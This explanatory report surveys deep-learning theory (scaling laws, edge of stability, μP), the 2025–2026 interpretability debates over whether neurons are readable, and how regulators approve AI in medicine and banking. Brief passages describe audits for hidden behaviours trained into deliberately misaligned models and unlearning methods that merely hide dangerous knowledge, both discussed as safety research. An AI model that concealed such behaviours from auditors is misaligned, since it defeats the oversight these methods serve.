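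DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, which it had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. For roughly the same amount of computing, the company could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of about 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. (In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants, but those also rank Chinchilla first.)

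This is an impressive prediction for an empirical law. The law has the same general form as Basquin's law for metal fatigue and a similar weakness, since engineers have to measure its constants again for each new kind of model or data. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

### The edge of stability

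Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. How large a step it can safely take depends on how sharply the surface curves. Along one direction, suppose that the loss is $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature and $x$ the distance from the lowest point. The slope is $Sx$, so with a learning rate of $\eta$ each step changes $x$ like this:

$$x\ \to\ (1-\eta S)\,x$$

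The table shows what happens at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Curvature $S$ | Each step multiplies $x$ by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | reaches the bottom at once |
| 150 | −0.5 | overshoots, but by less each time |
| 200 | −1 | bounces from side to side for ever |
| 210 | −1.1 | swings further out each time |

The threshold is $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. The textbook advice was to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$.

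Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to swing and the loss jumped. Training then recovered, with the sharpness staying at or just above 200 and the loss falling overall despite small rises. The same happened at other learning rates, each with its own threshold, and in many kinds of network, including a small language model. Following the textbook advice would also have been very slow. One standard image network would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while training at 0.16 took 329 steps.

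The textbook calculation fails because it treats the curvature $S$ as fixed. Suppose $S$ depends on another weight, $y$, so that the loss is $\tfrac12S(y)x^2$. The slope in the $y$ direction is $\tfrac12S'(y)x^2$. Training moves $y$ downhill, which lowers $S$, and the larger the swings in $x$, the faster this happens. Once $S$ drops below 200, the swings die away and $S$ can climb again.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The equation closely predicted the loss over long stretches of training in several practical kinds of network. Researchers found this tested mechanism for part of the training process within a few years of measuring the right quantity.

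But the equation covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and almost nobody trains networks that way. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and no formula predicts its value. No one can fully explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks, either.

### From small models to large ones

A large model costs too much to train repeatedly with different settings, so engineers would like to find the best settings on a small model. This doesn't work under the usual set-up, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

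A simplified calculation shows why. Adam, a popular training method, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If a neuron has $n$ inputs and the changes all push its total the same way, the total moves by about $n\eta$. Each step therefore has about 32 times the effect in a network 32 times as wide, so the engineer divides the learning rate for those weights by 32. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 8,192.

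Other parts of the network need different corrections. For instance, starting weights are random and partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of $n$. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Theorists derived it by asking which scalings would let an infinitely wide network learn new features. In tests on language models of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP.

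μP is a good example of Mokyr's point that people who know why something works can avoid useless trials. Still, Simon and colleagues admit that a theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at ordinary widths.

| Result | Use in practice | Where the theory applies |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | dividing computing power between model size and data | real models, but without an explanation |
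| μP | carrying settings from small models to large ones | infinitely wide networks |
| Doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles | changing the batch size; for Adam the rate rises by a factor of √2 | an idealised model of random batches |
| Edge of stability | little direct use so far | practical networks, but only with the whole dataset at each step |
| Straight-line networks | tracing which training data influenced an output | networks whose features hardly change |
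| Networks that only multiply and add | intuition | simplified models only |

### Replies to sceptics

Some sceptics say researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that today's successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. That is fair, but it will do little to reassure anyone worried about Amodei's dates. Simon and colleagues list ten major open problems that they expect theorists to be able to solve over the next decade.

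Their answer to the complaint that theorists study toy models is stronger. A theory of one small part can be useful without explaining a whole language model, as scaling laws and μP already are.

Others think researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues want both, but the theory of data may be the harder of the two. The exponents in scaling laws probably depend on patterns in text that nobody knows how to describe mathematically.

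They also considered it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That judgment looks less safe now than it did in April, since OpenAI's AI settled the two biggest open questions about linear programming in November. But those questions were stated exactly, while one of the ten open problems here is to define "feature". Their other reply, that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory people can understand, holds either way.

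The objection most relevant to safety is that a model's behavior is what matters. Simon and colleagues call the study of a model's goals and personality "psychology", and accept that their own work is further from it than interpretability is. They hope their theory will give interpretability firmer foundations, which would be a useful but indirect contribution.

### The argument that nobody can explain the valuable part

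Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a complete explanation of a large language model (LLM) is impossible. Cheng starts with expert systems, the AI programs of the 1980s, whose makers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge down as if-then rules.

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules describing what the model does with every input.
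3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Experience shows that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do.
6. That contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that nobody can capture in rules.

The third and fourth steps are weak. The rules that failed in the 1980s were the ones experts could state when asked, so their failure is little evidence about rules nobody has found yet. A trained network is also a finite list of arithmetic instructions that a person with unlimited time could follow. If that list counts as human-readable rules, the fourth step is false, because the list is exactly as capable as the model. If it doesn't count because it is too long to take in, the argument shows at most that no short set of rules covers everything the model can do.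 A short set could still cover some of the valuable abilities.

The second step also requires more than engineers usually need. They explained why the Comet's cabin cracked, though they could not predict every crack in every aircraft.

Cheng's deeper reason is "representation mismatch". People think in separate concepts and rules, while a network's billions of numbers all affect one another at once. This may well make a complete explanation impractical, but people can still learn something valuable from a network. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which grandmasters solved puzzles to learn concepts from the chess-playing system AlphaZero. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind its moves. It was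 hard to tell how fully they understood them, and they had learned by practice, without a verbal explanation, much as Cheng would expect.

Cheng also claims that for systems like these, practice "necessarily precedes theory, and may permanently outpace it". "Necessarily" is too strong, because the μP rules came from theory. The claim that practice may stay ahead is more plausible, mainly because practice keeps changing. Many language models had switched to other kinds of normalisation while researchers were still arguing about batch normalisation. The scaling laws above describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but AI companies now also depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of that later stage.

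### What average error leaves out

Loss has become important enough that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to inform safety standards shared by AI companies (essay quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who helped discover the scaling laws, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). His figures give two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, the same loss of about 0.904 but capability index scores of 127 and 142.5, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief. The difference in scores came from training after pretraining, the stage that loss measures.

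Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach models to be honest and harmless, so a forecast of pretraining loss is very little help in judging whether they have succeeded. Theorists also cannot predict what a given network will learn. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, notes that no general theory yet explains which features a nonlinear network learns or how its weights represent them.

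Even a perfect forecast of the loss could miss a rare and dangerous fault. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability 22,000 times too low, but only on one token in a million. That adds about 10 to the loss on that token, but only 0.00001 to the average loss. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was more than 5,000 times as large.

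## Inside a trained language model: what interpretability can now explain

A forecast of average loss can't locate a rare fault, because the fault is in a particular model's weights, which is where interpretability researchers look for it. From about 2020, most of them believed that individual neurons were too tangled to read, so they built elaborate tools to get around the problem. In the autumn of 2026, several groups reported that most neurons in modern language models are readable after all. Researchers now disagree about how much those readable neurons explain.

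### Why neurons looked unreadable

A language model is a stack that alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and MLP layers contain the neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model uses the final values to choose the next word.

In 2020 a group that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons because the network has too few to give each feature its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example: neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

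The geometry is easiest to see with three features and two neurons. Give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the results, and counting anything negative as zero. If only $f_1$ is present, the sums for the three features are 1, −½ and −½, and the two negative ones become zero. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are present together, each reads ½ instead of 1, so the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for vastly more directions that barely interfere. But in the two-neuron example, the first neuron changes for all three features, so a person who looks only at that neuron can't tell which one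 is present.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo the overlap. If $x$ is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder computes a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \hat x=Df$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to minimize $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes a poor copy and the second penalizes having many active features, so the result is a rough copy built from a few features at a time. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used this method on a model with only 512 neurons and found features that included one for God.

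The copies of the model's activations were not very good. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations with the copy at a single layer usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Researchers also worried that they were finding patterns that had nothing to do with what the model had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they applied the usual statistics, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar results from AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods, including some causal ones, can produce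 plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A sensible-looking label is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attempt to trace a whole computation is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic's researchers published in March 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a substitute for its MLP layers out of 30 million learned features, and then worked out which features activated which others on a given prompt. For Amodei's example, the capital of the state containing Dallas, their trace goes like this:

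1. The word "Dallas" activates features for the city, while "state" and "capital" activate features of their own.
2. The Dallas and "state" features activate features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions.
3. The "capital" features activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
4. These and the Texas features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

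There is also a weaker route that goes directly from Dallas to Austin without Texas.

The researchers tested the trace by changing the middle step. They replaced the Texas features with those active when the same question was about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for British Columbia it answered "Victoria", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". This is good evidence that the model looks up the state first, and the trace meets this report's definition of a mechanism, at least for the main route of one small computation.

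The method leaves a great deal out. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On a varied set of texts, their substitute model predicted the same next word as the original only half of the time, so each trace needed correction terms for whatever the features had missed. The method also did not explain why the attention layers moved the information they did. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its summary for a wider audience, Anthropic warned that some of what the tools show may not reflect the underlying model, and that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours per 30 words, 10,000 words of a model's reasoning would take about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

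Later researchers traced circuits without using the substitute model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that on many tasks, circuits made from a model's own neurons were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. The researchers traced the same kind of question, from city to state to capital, through ordinary neurons, and changed the model's answers by altering those neurons.

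### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for particular tasks. In work published in March 2025, the team tried to detect harmful requests from users, comparing detectors that used a few autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. On requests that differed from the training data, the probe was still almost perfect, while the feature-based detectors did distinctly worse. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

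In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the team led by Neel Nanda announced a broader change. It had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of whole models. It would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judge each method by measurable progress on a test task, whether or not the method produced a full explanation.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had gone further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that nobody should expect to compress a model with billions of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They thought a decade of effort had produced little of practical use. For example, they cited a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The study took months, and its explanation held only partly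 when the answers had labels other than A, B, C and D. People who study other complex systems, such as the weather, usually work with large-scale patterns rather than the smallest parts. Hendrycks wanted AI researchers to do the same, by finding and controlling patterns spread across many neurons.

This argument is more careful than Cheng's because its conclusion is that full explanation is a bad investment, not that it is impossible. But it depends partly on a poor record, which improved within eighteen months.

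### The cat and the car again

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the evidence that he had helped establish. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He calls the 26,000-word essay informal and a working hypothesis.

Cammarata went back to InceptionV1. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. The original example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. If it were, later neurons should recombine the pieces into a car feature, but Cammarata found none that did. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

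Superposition also predicts that a smaller network should have more tangled neurons, because it has less room. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. The new version had the same size and training data, but 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, compared with hardly any in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

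His alternative is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

If Cammarata is right, superposition was a reasonable explanation of InceptionV1 that most people accepted before anyone had tested it properly, as happened with internal covariate shift and batch normalisation. It could still be right for other networks, since researchers have built small ones that do store more features than they have neurons.

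Work outside Goodfire gives him some support. Many researchers use transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer does instead of copying its activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that in the later layers a substantial share of the active features were essentially single neurons. It counted a feature as matching a neuron when their cosine similarity was above 0.7, meaning that the two point within about 45 degrees of each other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next and had moved less from their random starting points, so some of them may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

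### From 1.7 per cent to 90

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023 he had started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

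Language models did not become fifty times more readable in three years. The two percentages measure different things.

The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 then used the description to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of a text, and the score measured how closely the guesses matched the neuron's actual activity. A true description could still score poorly if it was too vague to predict how active the neuron would be. In 2026 Cammarata asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have one main thing in common, which is a much easier test to pass.

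He also counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron's activation in a modern model can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. A neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for an unrelated one would seem to mix topics in a count of neurons, but he counts it as two poles with one topic each.

Weak activations matter even more. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, for illustration, that it is active on 100 passages, and that only the ten with the strongest activations are about the *Titanic*. A researcher who looks only at those ten would conclude that the neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, but if all 100 count equally, that description is wrong for 90 of them. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on such thresholds and on what counts as one thing. In small samples that he checked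 more closely, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

Those choices are defensible if the weak activations do little, which is something that researchers can test.

### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November 2026. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. For every token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen groups and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

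A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is larger than it sounds. By the scaling formula in the previous section, it would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to almost exactly Gopher's 1.99, which is what DeepMind would have got by training Chinchilla with about a quarter of the computing power. Qwen is a different model, so the comparison is rough. The result is still better than the one Bushnaq described for sparse autoencoders, where changing a single layer did more damage than changing every layer did here.

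Tigges and colleagues traced what each neuron takes in and what later neurons do with its output, then grouped its activations into "modes", each with one function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also found that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, which they checked in three ways:

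- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They switched the neuron off, which made the model worse, and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

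The simulated activations are the most convincing test because they show that the description captures something the model uses. The 95 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the second model is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active. Among 1,000 passages, the second model will probably find the right one, but it will also wrongly flag about 50 others.

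inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that Goodfire's figures on sparsity came from one model and left out part of it. Every token in that model also passes through a shared group of neurons, which Tigges and colleagues did not touch. Counting that group, they had kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons and not 7.8. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each family that has no router.

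| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed still rises. Reading a one-line description of each of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token, at five seconds a line, would take more than 16 days without sleep. This is the problem of size that Hendrycks described, and it remains even if every description is perfect. AI agents can read the descriptions much faster, but people would then have to trust the agents' summary.

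testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, was more concerned about which texts Goodfire had used. People want interpretability mainly for surprises, so descriptions that work on ordinary documents may be least reliable where they matter most. The post lists inputs to try: gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, odd strings known to make models misbehave, the instructions that companies give their models, and attempts to get round safeguards. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. These are fair tests, and Goodfire could run them on the same open model.

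### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached neurons from the other end. Shone did the work as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, Dunlap is at Anthropic, and they published on 23 November. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap asked what the neuron does to the output. When a neuron has activation $a$, it changes the residual stream $x$ like this:

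$$x\ \to\ x+a\,v$$

Each neuron's list of numbers $v$ is fixed, so the neuron can only push the model in one direction or the exact opposite, whatever activates it.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active on prompts about password cracking and on prompts about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because a well-known password cracker is called John the Ripper and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated topics. Its automatic description, which is based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

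They tested three standard objections to studying neurons, partly by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled |
| The same concept looks different in different layers | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
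| Facts are spread over many neurons | This is usually true, but the neurons involved generally represent things related to the fact |

The 1 per cent is a share of occasions, not neurons, and a neuron with two unrelated functions at different times would pass. The figure therefore does not correct Cammarata's 7 per cent or his 2 to 4 per cent.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for safety work. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's team had found much the same with sparse autoencoders. Unlike trained classifiers, neurons need no labelled examples, which is an advantage when looking for faults that nobody has thought of. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

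### Directions, attention and the "workspace"

Neurons are only part of a language model, and researchers at Goodfire had written earlier that they "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use one kind of tool for neurons, another for attention layers and a third for the residual stream, where a concept such as a rabbit may occupy several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

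Anthropic's 2026 "workspace" paper covers this wider picture. *J-Space*, an explainer on the subject, starts from the idea that a concept usually behaves like a direction in the model's activations rather than a single neuron. A related tool, the J-lens, translates such a direction into the words it makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to see that their neuron adds "John", so their results depend partly on how well the lens works.

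In a small replication, *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens produced only nine different top words across all the prompts, all of them filler, yet it seemed to beat an alternative at 7 of 11 layers. A lens can score well just by predicting common words, so a good score alone proves little. The replication doesn't refute results on modern models, since GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with switching neurons off are stronger evidence than the words from the lens.

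Other researchers at Anthropic have trained a model to describe activations in English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One turns a list of activations into a paragraph, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the paragraph. Training rewards both when the rebuilt list is close to the original. In tests, the paragraphs became more informative as training went on, and AI agents that used them were better at finding the fault in a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic has used the method in a pre-release audit. However, the training does not reward a paragraph for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm their main findings by other means.

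### Hilton, Potts and Nanda

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the reaction to Cammarata's essay. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models.

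Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent differ by a factor of about 9,000, but both could be right. Qwen3-32B has roughly 1.6 million neurons and 32 billion weights, or about 20,000 weights per neuron. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how most of them combine to produce an answer. Researchers have not agreed on what 100 per cent of a model's workings would be, so Hilton's number is best read as a strong opinion that almost everything is still unexplained.

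Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The November papers partly answer the first criticism by reporting experiments that others can repeat. They do little to address the second, since the hard part may be how neurons work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. He also says that some people have taken his claims too far and that the news is not a full solution.

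Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. That fits his team's 2025 decision. If the aim is to solve particular safety problems, readable neurons are a convenient place to start, but they don't solve those problems by themselves.

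### Naming, explaining and ruling out

Much of this dispute is about three achievements that people tend to treat as one: identifying what a part of the model does, explaining one behaviour, and ruling out a behaviour in all cases.

Interpretability has advanced furthest in naming the parts of a model. As of late 2026, AI agents can write a useful description of most neurons in an open language model, at least for their strong activations, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Weak activations and attention layers are less well described.

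An experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a feature's description is not a reliable guide to whether the feature affects a model's answer. When someone asks a model for the colour of a sapphire, for example, several of its features appear to represent blue. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such candidates with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when they pushed it in the opposite direction. Someone choosing by description alone would often have picked a feature that didn't change the answer.

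Researchers can explain one behaviour when it is short and they have time to test the parts, as they did with Dallas. Such explanations are sometimes useful. Companies have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack, and Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. But good descriptions of individual neurons don't automatically add up to a good explanation of a computation. Suppose researchers understand 97 per cent of a model's neurons and a computation runs through 100 of them, chosen independently. The chance that they understand all 100 is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent. An explanation can still be good with a few gaps if they are unimportant, but somebody has to check that they are.

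Nobody can yet use these tools to show that a language model will never behave in a certain way. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B are not understood, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and a harmful behaviour might need only a few. It could also come from a rare mode of a neuron that already has a correct label, like the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron.

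In very small networks, researchers have come close to ruling out a behaviour. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied 151 transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Each had one layer, compared with 64 in Qwen3-32B. The researchers used what they knew of the mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input. The better they understood the network, the shorter the proof could be. But small unexplained errors added up from step to step and weakened the guarantee.

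## How AI systems come to be trusted in high-stakes work

Nobody can yet give a guarantee of that kind for a network large enough to be useful, and the people who approve AI for serious work do so without one. American regulators have allowed more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices onto the market, and banks have relied on statistical models for decades. Regulators mostly check whether a system performs its intended task well. Nearly all the systems they have approved do one narrow job, while companies release general language models largely on their own judgement.

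### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-based devices, such as software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 of them in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The FDA lists devices that reached the market by any of three routes:

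- 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale
- a De Novo request, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk
- premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, which usually requires clinical trials

None of these routes requires the manufacturer to explain how a neural network reaches its answers. When the list stood at 950 devices, the agency described its check as "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Reviewers also consider whether the patients in the studies were suitably diverse.

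The FDA clears each device for a stated use, which is close to what London recommended for medical AI. But most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which often doesn't involve a trial of whether patients do better. That route also partly resembles the "grandfathering" that aviation regulators gave up. Two programs may read the same kind of scan with similar accuracy and still fail on different patients, so the older program's record is only weak evidence about the newer one.

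The FDA has partly addressed the problem of AI products that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, but it still needs one for any significant change outside the plan.

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about a patient is therefore using a product that the agency has not authorised for that purpose.

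### Bank models

A bank's model might estimate how many borrowers will default, and a bad estimate can cost a lot of money. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, recommends three kinds of check.

Banks should first check whether the model's design is sound, including its assumptions and choice of data. They should also compare its outputs with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of loans would default and 4 per cent did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. Finally, banks should keep monitoring the model, because customers and markets change.

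The check on design comes closest to requiring an understanding of how a model works, but the regulators accept that studying a model's theory isn't always practical. When it isn't, they suggest alternatives, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They also won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before finishing the checks if it takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use.

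The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still manage the risks of using them, but without detailed advice for these models, which are the hardest to explain. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about these systems. Banks keep their own inventories of models, so there is no public count to compare with the FDA's.

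American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, such as a short credit history or high debts. These reasons can help an applicant find a mistake in the record, but a lender can give them without anyone knowing how the model combined thousands of numbers.

Some people in banking do want to examine how AI models work internally. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Monitoring is a sensible use for the present tools because a warning can be useful even when the explanation behind it has gaps, as long as somebody has measured how often the warnings are right.

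### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more explanation than either set of American rules. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and some kinds of policing. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, test its accuracy, and give customers enough information to interpret its output. The customer must put someone in charge of the system who understands its limits and can overrule it.

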